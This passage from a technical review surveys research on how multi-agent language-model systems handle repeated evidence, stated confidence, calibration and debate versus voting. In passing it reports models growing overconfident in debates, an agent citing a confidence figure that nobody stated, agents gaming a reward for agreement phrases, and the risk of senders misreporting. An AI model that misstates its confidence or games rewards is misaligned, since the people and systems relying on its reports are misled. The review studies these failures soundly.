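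A rule that gives each source one vote, based on the majority of its reports, has less than half the error of the earliest-report rule at zero dependence (an average of 0.019 against 0.045 over all possible cases). Another version of the prompt included an explanation that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something. This version did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it corrected much less of Haiku's double counting than the instruction to count each source once. At full dependence, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for that instruction.

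The study was preregistered, but these model-by-model comparisons were not among its two main tests. Its prompts also gave the receiver far more information than a real one usually has. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact dependence and the error rates behind it, and described the dependence in words on a four-step scale. Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information posterior in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. When given the numbers, both had done so in all 998. The follow-up ran later and, for Opus, through a different service, so the missing numbers may not explain the whole drop. A model also can't be expected to reproduce a figure to three decimals from a verbal description.

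### Other corrections in the prompt

Shao and colleagues also summarise *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which put statements about sources and a rule for using them into the prompts of models that combine reports. The statements could reduce the effect of truly distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, a small loss in the same direction as the one for Opus and Sol.

Some models may be able to identify that two reports share a source without using that fact in their choices. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios in which two sources disagree. It changed one feature at a time, such as whether the reports rested on independent evidence, and measured how far each model's choices shifted. Independence shifted the choices of GPT-5.4 by 70.2 percentage points and those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 55.0, but those of GPT-6 Sol by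 only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol did respond to track records, and its choices reversed completely when the two sources exchanged them. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but exchanging the records had no effect on its choices. These scenarios have no single right answer, so the shifts measure influence rather than accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompts of three Qwen models. In the two 27-billion-parameter models, adding a principle for weighing evidence to a structured record of that evidence made choices 39.2 and 47.2 points more sensitive to track records. The smaller model changed its response to shared evidence instead. A well-filled evidence field may therefore have little effect on a receiver that has no instructions for using it, and the same instructions can affect two receivers differently.

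### Training the receiver

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini rather than changing their prompts. They used sets of artificial reports with links that showed which report came from which. A report could pass on an earlier observation or introduce a new one. The training penalised a model if its log-odds moved when a report only passed on an earlier observation. It also penalised the model if a new observation moved the log-odds by the wrong amount, however many repetitions had come before.

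The comparison models were trained only on the correct probabilities for individual sets of reports. After eight repetitions of old evidence, their log-odds had drifted by 1.01 and 1.11. A drift of 1 would turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.73. Models trained with the extra penalties drifted by 0.09 for Qwen and 0.12 for Phi. Their typical error in responding to new observations was also lower, by 41% and 44%.

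A model could avoid drift by ignoring everything after the first report. To test for this, Huang and colleagues compared reports with the same author and result that differed only in whether the links marked them as copies or new observations. The comparison models responded to this difference at about 3% and 7% of the correct strength, and the models with the extra penalties at 78% and 77%. Part of the improvement may come from more varied examples, because the new method used 13 versions of each case and the comparison used seven. All the links were correct and came with the reports, so the experiments don't show what happens when a link is missing.

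### Correcting the count outside the model

A program can also do the discounting before or instead of the language model, as Bara's program with the formula does. *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission that Shao and colleagues describe, deals with agents whose retrieved documents partly overlap, and it also makes the correction in a program, the one that combines the agents' answers.

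In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) leave the final judgment to the model but control how it receives the evidence. A program receives a list of which records share a source, removes exact copies within each group, joins the remaining passages, and gives the model one record per source. The model therefore does not need to understand provenance.

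The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on whether the evidence is divided into records correctly. Liu and colleagues presented the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, either as one record or, wrongly, as four. On four small open models, the false split raised the probability of the answer the text argued for, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. A program that merges records too readily can therefore remove about as much support as double counting adds.

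Shao and colleagues also found that arranging the six reports under source headings reduced the average error by less than 0.002. This doesn't necessarily contradict the effects above, because the headings changed only the layout. The model still saw six reports and had already been told which ones shared a source, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the number of records without telling the model why. For small models at least, sending one record per source seems safer than sending every report and relying on labels.

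### Errors that different models share

Agents can be dependent even if they have read different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If a question has four options and the models choose among the three wrong ones at random, this would happen a third of the time. Counting only questions that both models get wrong prevents two good models from looking dependent just because both are usually right.

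The study found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so among models that are accurate, share a developer or share a base architecture. Replacing weak agents with strong ones can therefore make their agreement less informative, even though each agent is more reliable. If three agents always make the same errors, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single agent. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states more generally that perfectly correlated votes count as only one vote.

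How much this matters depends on the task. In Bara's experiment one model read every memo, but with 16 different memos, assuming independence still gave intervals that were about right, apparently because the model's misreadings were specific to each memo. Kim and colleagues gave different models the same questions, so a misconception the models shared could affect every answer. Two agents that rely on what they learned in training, or apply the same faulty rule to different documents, are closer to the case Kim and colleagues tested.

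A list of documents can't show this kind of dependence. Bara also points out that a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it or add to it from its training, so its output can contain evidence that isn't in the record.

### What the evidence field has to contain

For a receiver to discount repeated evidence properly, an evidence field needs three things that a one-line summary usually lacks. With the failing test, they might look like this:

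| Content | Example | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | Test run 4312 | Notice that two claims rest on the same run |
| Path of the claim | Agent A ran the test; agent B read A's log; agent C summarised B's message | Tell a new observation from a relay, and see which models handled it |
| Estimate of dependence | A correlation of 0.6 between the errors of two readings of the log | Give three agreeing readings the weight of about 1.3 |

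A receiver with only the identifier would count the source once, which was the wrong rule for Opus and Sol. It couldn't tell three copies of a measurement from three measurements by the same laboratory unless it also had the path, including a record of what each agent did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes the evidence an agent had available from the evidence it used, and notes that a relevant source may still not support the claim that cites it.

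The path should also mark what an agent added. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read the same feed and drew unverified connections between its items. The groups accepted rumours more than half the time, both by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections came from an agent, so later agents don't mistake a repeated interpretation for a second piece of evidence.

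Software can record the identifier and the path as the agents work. The dependence between the reports must be estimated from cases with known answers, as Bara did with 100 fictional companies before the main experiment, and the estimate may not carry over to another model or kind of document. Without an estimate, a receiver can calculate the posterior twice, once as if the reports were copies and once as if they were independent. For two reports of 0.7 that started from even odds, the results are 0.70 and 0.845. If the receiver would act the same way at both figures, it doesn't need the estimate. Otherwise, it has a reason to ask the senders for more detail or run the test again.

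## Experiments on stated confidence

The corrections for repeated evidence adjust how much a stated confidence such as 0.7 counts, but they don't test whether the sender had good reason to state it. On most benchmarks the proposition is "my answer is correct", so researchers can compare an agent's confidence with how often it is right. They can also test whether the agents and programs that receive the number make better decisions because of it.

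### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) told models to end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) asked three times and averaged the replies.

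A program can also calculate a score from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, since a language model gives every possible next token a probability before it writes one. Lin and Hooi multiply the probabilities of an answer's n tokens and take the nth root, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Elahi and colleagues also subtract the score that the same answer gets when the question is blank, because some answers are likely whatever the question. Both scores measure how predictable the answer is to the model, not how likely it is to be true. A model that has just written out a faulty calculation ending in 14 will give 14 a very high probability as its answer.

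The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. If seven of ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. This requires ten answers instead of one, and it misses any error that the model makes every time, like the repeated misreadings of Bara's memos.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with the agreement between their sampled answers on difficult questions. It scored both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless measure gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Stated confidence scored 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, while agreement between samples scored about 0.85 for both.

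### Calibration before and after correction

Confidence scores can rank answers well and still be far too high. The usual measure of this error is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence range, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 but are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the expected calibration error is 10 percentage points.

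Lin and Hooi measured it for the final answers of debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BBH (Big-Bench Hard) is a mix of reasoning tasks.

| Source of the confidence | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Asking, uncorrected | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| Asking, after Platt scaling | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 19.4 | 24.7 |
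| Token probabilities, after Platt scaling | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With uncorrected token probabilities, the system answered 74.8% of BBH questions correctly. If it had been completely certain of every answer, its calibration error would have been 25.2 points. The measured error was 24.7, so its confidence scores were close to 100% for almost every answer.

Platt scaling fits a curve, P = σ(As + B), to earlier answers known to be right or wrong, and uses it to turn a raw score s into a probability. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fit determines A and B. Lin and Hooi also tried two alternatives. Histogram binning replaces a score with the share of earlier answers in the same range that were right. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a constant. On a yes-or-no question, a constant of 2 would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.91. Both alternatives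 were less dependable than Platt scaling, and histogram binning raised the error of the stated scores on BBH from 21.7 to 26.6.

All these models date from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be better at estimating whether their own answers are right. Opus and Sol calculated nearly exact posteriors in Shao and colleagues' experiment, but they worked from probabilities given in the prompt, so the experiment did not test how well they detect their own errors.

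### What a debate does to confidence

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports debates in which each side stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the average over both sides should be 50%. In debates between different models, the average was 72.9% at the opening and 83.3% by the close. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the models were told that the odds were even, it still rose from 50% to 57.1%. Both sides became more confident, although at least one of them should have become less so. However, expecting to win is different from expecting to be right, because a model could in principle expect to win with a weak case.

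*CRAwDAD* (2025) describes debates between two models, one of them Qwen3, about questions of cause and effect. Confidence never fell below 60%, which is unsurprising because the prompt told the models to be confident. It jumped once the two agreed. Agreement justifies some increase if the models reached the answer independently, but not for a model that merely gave in to its opponent.

A debater's role may also affect its token probabilities. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini agents discussed what score an essay deserved. The Constructor argued for a range of scores, and the Auditor attacked the argument. GPT-5-mini then judged how well each agent had followed its instructions, justified its claims and used evidence from the essay.

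In the middle of the responses, the Constructor's token probabilities were about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's, although the same model wrote both. The Constructor's confidence also tracked the quality of its reasoning more closely. The correlation between confidence and the judge's ratings averaged 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. For detecting responses with a severe failure, such as invented evidence, confidence had an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor.

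These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues computed many versions of the confidence score, using different stretches of the text and different statistics, and reported the strongest correlation for each rating. They used one judge, have so far tested only essay scoring, and did not report whether the final scores were correct. The title therefore overstates the results, which don't show that confident agents were wrong. The results do suggest that a single confidence cut-off for accepting an agent's claims would treat supporters and critics differently.

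### Showing the score to other agents

In the *CRAwDAD* debates, models changed their answers more often when the opponent was more confident. It is unclear whether they responded to the stated confidence itself or to more convincing arguments that came with it.

Lin and Hooi's system, ConfMAD, comes closer to isolating the number. GPT-4o-mini debates with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Both models first answer alone, then take turns for two rounds. Each message contains an argument, an answer and a confidence score, and the prompt tells the agents to pay special attention to the scores. A control version runs the same debate without them. Besides MMLU and BBH, the benchmarks include MATH, a set of competition problems, and BIGGSM, which has long arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

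| Partner and benchmark | Better model alone | Debate without scores | Stated scores, raw | Stated scores, Platt | Token scores, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama, BBH | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama, MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
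| Phi, BBH | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| Phi, MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Phi, MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 |

On average, debate with stated scores and Platt scaling was 3.6 points more accurate than debate without scores, and debate with scaled token scores was 3.3 points more accurate. About two-thirds of the gain from stated scores came from the raw scores and the rest from the scaling. For token scores, the raw scores and the scaling contributed about equally.

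The comparison is flawed because the scores also affect how the system chooses its final answer. With scores, it takes the more confident agent's answer, while without them it holds a vote and picks an answer at random if the two agents disagree. The scores could therefore have helped even if neither agent had read them. But each agent's last answer also improved, in all 32 comparisons with Platt-scaled scores and by about 3 points on average. Choosing the more confident agent added only 0.5 to 0.7 points to the average of the two agents' accuracies, so most of the benefit came from how the agents used the scores.

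Platt scaling doesn't normally change how one agent's answers rank against each other, because it maps higher scores to higher probabilities, but it does change how the agents' scores compare. In debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, Lin and Hooi looked at cases where, after the first exchange, one agent was right, the other was wrong, and their scores differed. With raw token scores, the right agent had the higher score in only 27 of 99 cases. With Platt scaling, it did in 100 of 174, which is better but still close to chance.

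The agents don't always read the scores correctly. In one published transcript about the crops of an ancient Chinese culture, Llama's answer of millet, cabbage and rice has a confidence score of 85, and GPT-4o-mini abandons its own answer, which included maize. In the last round, GPT-4o-mini refers to its opponent's "high confidence score of 92", a figure that appears nowhere else in the exchange. Llama had also pointed out that maize comes from the Americas, and that argument alone could have persuaded GPT-4o-mini.

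The format of the number seems to matter less than the correction. Rounding scores to a scale from 0 to 10 made little difference on MMLU and MATH, and changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +1.0 points on the other two benchmarks. Adding a third debater reduced the benefit of showing scores but did not remove it. Lin and Hooi did not compare ConfMAD with a majority vote among several answers produced without debate, so their results can't show whether debate is worthwhile.

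### Letting a program use the score

Elahi and colleagues ran their own implementation of ConfMAD and got much worse results. They used 30 pairings of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, six for each of five benchmarks. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. VAST and EZStance ask whether a text is for or against something, and HatEval whether it is hate speech. The fifth is a set of college-level MMLU questions. This table shows the change in F1, in points, compared with the better of the two models working alone. The last two rows use stated confidence:

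| System | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate only if the first answers differ | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| ConfMAD | −5.3 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −2.8 | +4.4 |
| Confidence-gated fusion | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

ConfMAD did about as well as ordinary debate, so showing the scores added almost nothing here. This may be partly because Elahi and colleagues report ordinary debate using the model that did better on separate validation data, which is harder to beat than a random choice between two agents. Most of the models were also small, and in four of the tasks the right label partly depends on interpretation. Lin and Hooi's 3-point gain may therefore depend on their models and benchmarks.

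The last row shows the method Elahi and colleagues propose. The agents read each other's reasoning but not each other's scores, which go to a program. The program first corrects the scores with a curve fitted separately for each model on answers with known results. It then works in two steps.

The first step, the gate, replaces an agent's original answer with its answer after the debate only if the agent's log-odds have risen by more than a threshold that the program learned from validation data. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent whose confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.80 gains 0.98 in log-odds and switches to the new answer. An agent that goes from 0.60 to 0.65 gains only 0.21, so the program keeps the original answer and its score.

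The second step combines the two remaining answers. If they agree, the program adds their log-odds. If they differ, it keeps the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds from its own. Two agents that give the same answer with confidence 0.8 therefore reach 0.94. If one has confidence 0.8 and the other has 0.6 in a different answer, the program keeps the first answer with confidence 0.73.

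This arithmetic assumes the agents have independent evidence, but they don't once they have read each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount, also fitted on validation data. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two agreeing agents count as about 1.3 independent ones, and the combined confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.86. Without changing any answers, the discount reduced the calibration error from 11.2 to 6.3 points for stated confidence and from 10.0 to 5.5 for token probabilities.

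The method improved the confidence values more than the answers. One test discards the least confident answers step by step and tracks the accuracy of the rest. The area under the resulting curve is larger if wrong answers are discarded first. Compared with the better single model, gated fusion raised this area by 1.4 to 7.8 points with stated confidence and by 4.6 to 11.0 points with token probabilities. Ordinary debate with stated confidence lowered it on every benchmark except MMLU. A group of agents that can refer doubtful cases to a person would benefit from better confidence values even if its overall accuracy stayed the same.

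Gating without fusion did worse than the full method, and so did combining the agents' first answers without a debate. Exchanging reasoning therefore helped, as long as the program could reject the outcome. The experiments don't include a majority vote between different agents because they used only two.

### Training agents to use the score

Zhu and colleagues trained the agents. They started from a mathematical model of debate by Choi and colleagues (2025), in which each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and every answer the agent hears adds 1 to that answer's count. If an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, its belief in the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6. It then hears five answers from agents like itself. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the counts become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 0.6. In this model, debate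 changes individual agents' beliefs but does not make the agents right more often on average.

Confidence can break the tie. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, and the agent adds those weights instead of 1, the counts become 5.4 and 2.8, and the belief rises to 0.66. If the two confidence values are swapped, the belief falls to 0.54. Confidence helps only if right answers tend to have higher scores and the agents take the scores into account.

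Training addressed the two conditions in turn. Agents first learned to state a confidence from 0 to 10, with a reward based on log loss. Zhu and colleagues had to use hard questions, because on easy ones the models were mostly right and stated a confidence of 10 every time. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. Calibration error fell from 25.7 to 16.7 points for Llama and from 21.7 to 15.3 for Qwen, which still left the scores fairly inaccurate.

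In the second stage, agents read the others' answers and confidence values and earned rewards for being right and well calibrated. At first they learned to ignore the discussion and write only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues then added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" or "convinced". The agents visibly engaged with the discussion again, although they could earn this reward without considering the others' answers.

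In the tests, five copies of a model debated for five rounds and then voted. Some versions began with a more varied set of answers, selected from ten candidates. These are the averages over six benchmarks, in percent, calculated from the published results:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
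| Debate after confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start, no training | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied start, training without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Varied start, confidence training | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Confidence training therefore turned a debate that lost to majority vote into one that beat it, by 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The trained debate won in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes by as little as 0.2 points. The gains were larger on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, two sets of science questions that were not part of the training, so memorisation is unlikely to explain them. Comparing the last two rows better isolates the effect of the confidence reward, which added about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama.

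However, the vote used only five answers, while five agents debating for five rounds write 25. A vote among 25 answers would have been a fairer comparison, as would a vote among the trained agents without debate.

### Labels that mislead

In the LLM Delegate Protocol that Prakash describes, the record attached to each result lists the agent, the version of its model, the message format, and a confidence score with its method. Two other fields show whether anyone has verified the result and whether it passed.

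To test the value of this record, Prakash had a model combine the opinions of three agents on 15 tasks. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the decisions from 1 to 10:

| Labels | Average decision quality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7.65 | 1.21 |
| None | 7.85 | 1.84 |
| One agent's score inflated to 0.99 and marked as verified | 6.85 | 2.66 |

Prakash concludes that unverified confidence is worse than none, but the evidence is weak. The difference between accurate labels and no labels could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The paper gives no p-value for the fall to 6.85, but if we treat the ratings as independent, that fall of 1.0 is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it too. The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and there was only one judge. Most importantly, the misleading label both inflated the confidence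 and falsely marked the result as verified. A receiver has good reason to trust a verified result, so the experiment can't show how much harm an inflated self-report would do on its own.

The protocol's best-known result concerns a different part of the message. When a request for work had separate fields for the task type, instruction and expected output, the average was 765 tokens, compared with 1,215 for plain text (p = 0.031). This 37% saving applies to requests, and a claim with its evidence may not shrink as much. The judge rated the results 5.70 with fields and 5.54 without, but the ratings varied so widely (standard deviations of about 3 and 4 points on 20 tasks) that a real loss of quality could have gone undetected.

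Prakash's other results are mixed:

- Choosing agents by their identity cards gave an average quality of 6.80, compared with 7.43 for matching skill names and 6.95 for choosing at random. None of these differences is significant. Easy tasks took 2.9 seconds instead of 34.8, because they went to the smallest model, but the average over all tasks was slower.
- Keeping the conversation on the receiving side, so that the sender need not repeat it, reduced the total from 16,010 to 12,990 tokens over ten rounds.
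- In simulations, the protocol detected 96% of unauthorised requests, compared with 6% for A2A, and completed every task after a communication failure, compared with 35%. These figures follow from which checks each protocol defines, and no real attacks or failures took place.

### Keeping or dropping the number

There is a reasonable case for leaving confidence out of the message. Raw scores are often close to 100% whether or not the answer is right, and both sides' scores can rise during the same debate. Receivers may defer to these scores. In InfoDelphi, exchanging forecasts without rationales did no better than exchanging nothing. Even exact probabilities can leave out information the group needs. Under Alqithami's contracts, the sender's confidence has no effect, and only checked evidence can change a belief.

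A biased confidence score can still be useful to a receiver that knows the bias. ConfMAD and gated fusion both rely on this, using curves fitted to each model's past answers. Lin and Hooi fitted theirs to 200 answers for BIGGSM and 1,000 for each of the other benchmarks. The strongest argument for keeping the score is that Lin and Hooi improved on debate without scores and Elahi and colleagues obtained better-ordered confidence, both using ordinary models without special training.

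But correcting confidence scores with an agent's track record can't add information that the scores lacked. If an agent states 0.95 for right and wrong answers alike, the receiver still can't tell from the corrected figure which claims to check.

The record also has to come from similar conditions. Lin and Hooi fitted their curves to answers from before the debate and then applied them to answers given during it. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama on BIGGSM, the calibration error of the corrected stated scores was between 2 and 4 points on the data used for fitting, but 22.6 points for the final answers. Lin and Hooi did not test whether a curve fitted on one benchmark works on another. Real groups often work on tasks where nobody has a few hundred marked answers. A record of honest claims also does not guarantee that a sender won't later misreport on purpose.

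Without a record, the receiver could adjust the stated confidence according to the quality of the argument. In an example from Chang's *EVINCE* (2024), one model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three diseases, and a second model rates the supporting arguments at 50%, 100% and 50%. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, which makes the second disease the most likely. In Chang's tests on 304 patient records, GPT-4 and Claude 3 together reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 alone. The system also used debate and several other devices, so the gain may not come from this correction. The correction relies heavily on the second model's ratings, and when Yang and colleagues had a language model grade arguments, its grades had almost no correlation with human ratings.

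A message that keeps the confidence score should therefore include what a receiver needs to look up the right record: the model and its version, how it produced the score, and whether it did so before or after reading other agents' messages. Prakash's format already has fields for the first two. A new version of a model may need a new record, even if the agent's name stays the same.

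## How free-form debate performs and where it fails

Free text can sometimes show a receiver what is wrong with a particular claim, whereas a track record can show only how often an agent's claims are wrong. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave agents logic puzzles about characters who are knights (always truthful), knaves (always lying) or spies (free to do either). In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is. Suppose an agent decides that Olivia is a knight. If it writes out its reasoning, another agent can point out that Violet's statement is true exactly when Rachel's is, so Olivia's statement must be false and she cannot be a knight.

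A claim triple could report that Olivia is a knight with a confidence of 0.8 and quote her statement correctly as evidence. The mistake is in the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, which a triple has no field for. Free text can include that reasoning, as well as caveats and objections that no designer expected, such as an agent's admission that it ran a test only once. If agents can recognise good objections, groups should become more accurate as they talk.

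### Debate and voting on the same questions

Researchers first proposed debate between AI systems as a way for a judge to supervise them. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, by Du, Li and colleagues (2023), introduced a version meant to produce better answers, in which the debate ends in a majority vote. Du and colleagues reported improvements in arithmetic, strategic reasoning and factual accuracy.

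A debate that ends in a vote could improve answers through the discussion or through the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by also counting the votes before anyone had spoken. They used five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, with these average scores in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote among five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
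| Debate, everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| The same, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each agent reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Most forms of debate beat a single Llama answer, which fits the early reports. But voting alone improved on that answer more than any form of debate did, with a fraction of the compute, so on average the discussion undid part of the gain from voting.

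With Qwen, debate's whole deficit comes from two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, the two-round debate in which all agents read each other's answers averaged 70.3%, compared with 69.1% for the vote. With Llama, the vote still led by 1.4 points on those five. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, so some scores may also reflect unfinished or badly formatted answers. The larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% alone on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the 7B model scored 87.1%. With five copies of the larger model, voting and the best debates scored within half a point of each other.

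### Why talking may not raise the average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with the model of belief change that Zhu and colleagues later used to train agents, in which every answer an agent hears adds 1 to its count for that answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total. (Strictly, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, the many-answer version of the Beta distribution, and then draws its answer from those.)

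Suppose the agent's counts total A and its belief in the right answer is p. It hears n answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is q. Then

expected new belief = (A × p + n × q)/(A + n)

If q equals p, the expected new belief is also p. A process like this, whose expected next value is always its current value, is a martingale. A single debate can still raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but over many debates these changes cancel out. For example, if an agent has counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, its belief rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after it hears five right answers, or falls to 0.3 after it hears five wrong ones.

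The same model may explain why a discussion can make the final vote worse. Five independent agents with a belief of 0.6 reach a correct majority 68.3% of the time. After one round in which all five hear the same five answers, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. Because they heard the same answers, the agents now tend to be wrong together, as happens whenever several reports share evidence.

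Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy before voting barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts. But the model seems incomplete, given Qwen's results on arithmetic. A single answer was right 81.4% of the time and a vote without debate 99.0%, but a vote after three rounds of debate was right only 67.0% of the time. A loss of independence among the agents could hardly push the vote so far below the accuracy of a single agent.

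Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debate towards right answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average in the two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting on the initial answers. A third version locked an agent's answer once it was correct, and scored up to 84%. This version needs the answer key, and random guessing would also score well under it, because an agent that keeps guessing eventually picks the right option and then has to keep it.

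### Agents with something to learn

The martingale argument assumes that agents respond only to each other's answers and that the speakers are, on average, as likely to be right as the listener. Agents that have different evidence and share it in their messages violate the first assumption. Suppose two agents face a yes-or-no question, and each has only a sensor that is right 70% of the time. An agent's average belief in the true answer is 0.58 when it knows only its own reading and 0.64 after the two exchange readings. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, the Qwen models went from about half right to entirely right after one question and one reply. A vote could not have produced this improvement, because neither agent could work out the answer alone.

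Checking reasoning can also raise the average without any new evidence. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 hears three right answers and two wrong ones, finds a calculation error behind one of the wrong ones, and ignores that answer. Its counts become 6 and 3, so its belief rises to 0.67 instead of staying at 0.6. In practice, the gain depends on how often language models find such errors and how often they are talked out of correct steps.

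Differences in ability do not help by themselves. If two agents have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 in the correct answer, and both sets of counts total 5, one exchange moves them to 0.74 and 0.46. The better agent gets worse, and the average stays the same. The average would rise only if the better agent were also harder to sway. Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

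A majority vote also fails whenever only a minority has the right answer. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for debate among models that grade other models' work.

### Puzzles with checkable steps

The knight puzzles should suit debate well, because an agent can test a proposed solution against the characters' statements. Wu and colleagues had three agents assign a role to every character and then discuss the characters one at a time. After each discussion, every agent could revise its answer for that character. The group took a vote on each role, with a supervisor model such as GPT-5 to break ties. The table gives the percentage of right solutions:

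| | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent, before debate | 35.3 | 27.1 | 22.7 |
| Average agent, after debate | 77.1 | 55.6 | 44.9 |
| Group, before debate | 17.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Group, after debate | 69.3 | 46.7 | 36.0 |

The average agent's score roughly doubled, whereas under a martingale the expected score would stay the same. But the procedure also made each agent recheck the puzzle character by character, and none of the controlled comparisons includes an agent that does this alone. Some of the improvement may come from this extra reasoning rather than from the other agents' arguments. If ties counted as wrong before the debate, the group scores also exaggerate the improvement, because the supervisor settled ties after it.

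Wu and colleagues varied six factors: team size, team composition, discussion order, the number of passes through the puzzle, puzzle difficulty, and whether agents could see each other's confidence. Stronger models did better, and mixing different strong models helped a little. Larger teams also did better, but the fourth agent was always the strongest one, so either size or ability could explain the improvement. Neither a second pass nor a different discussion order had a significant effect.

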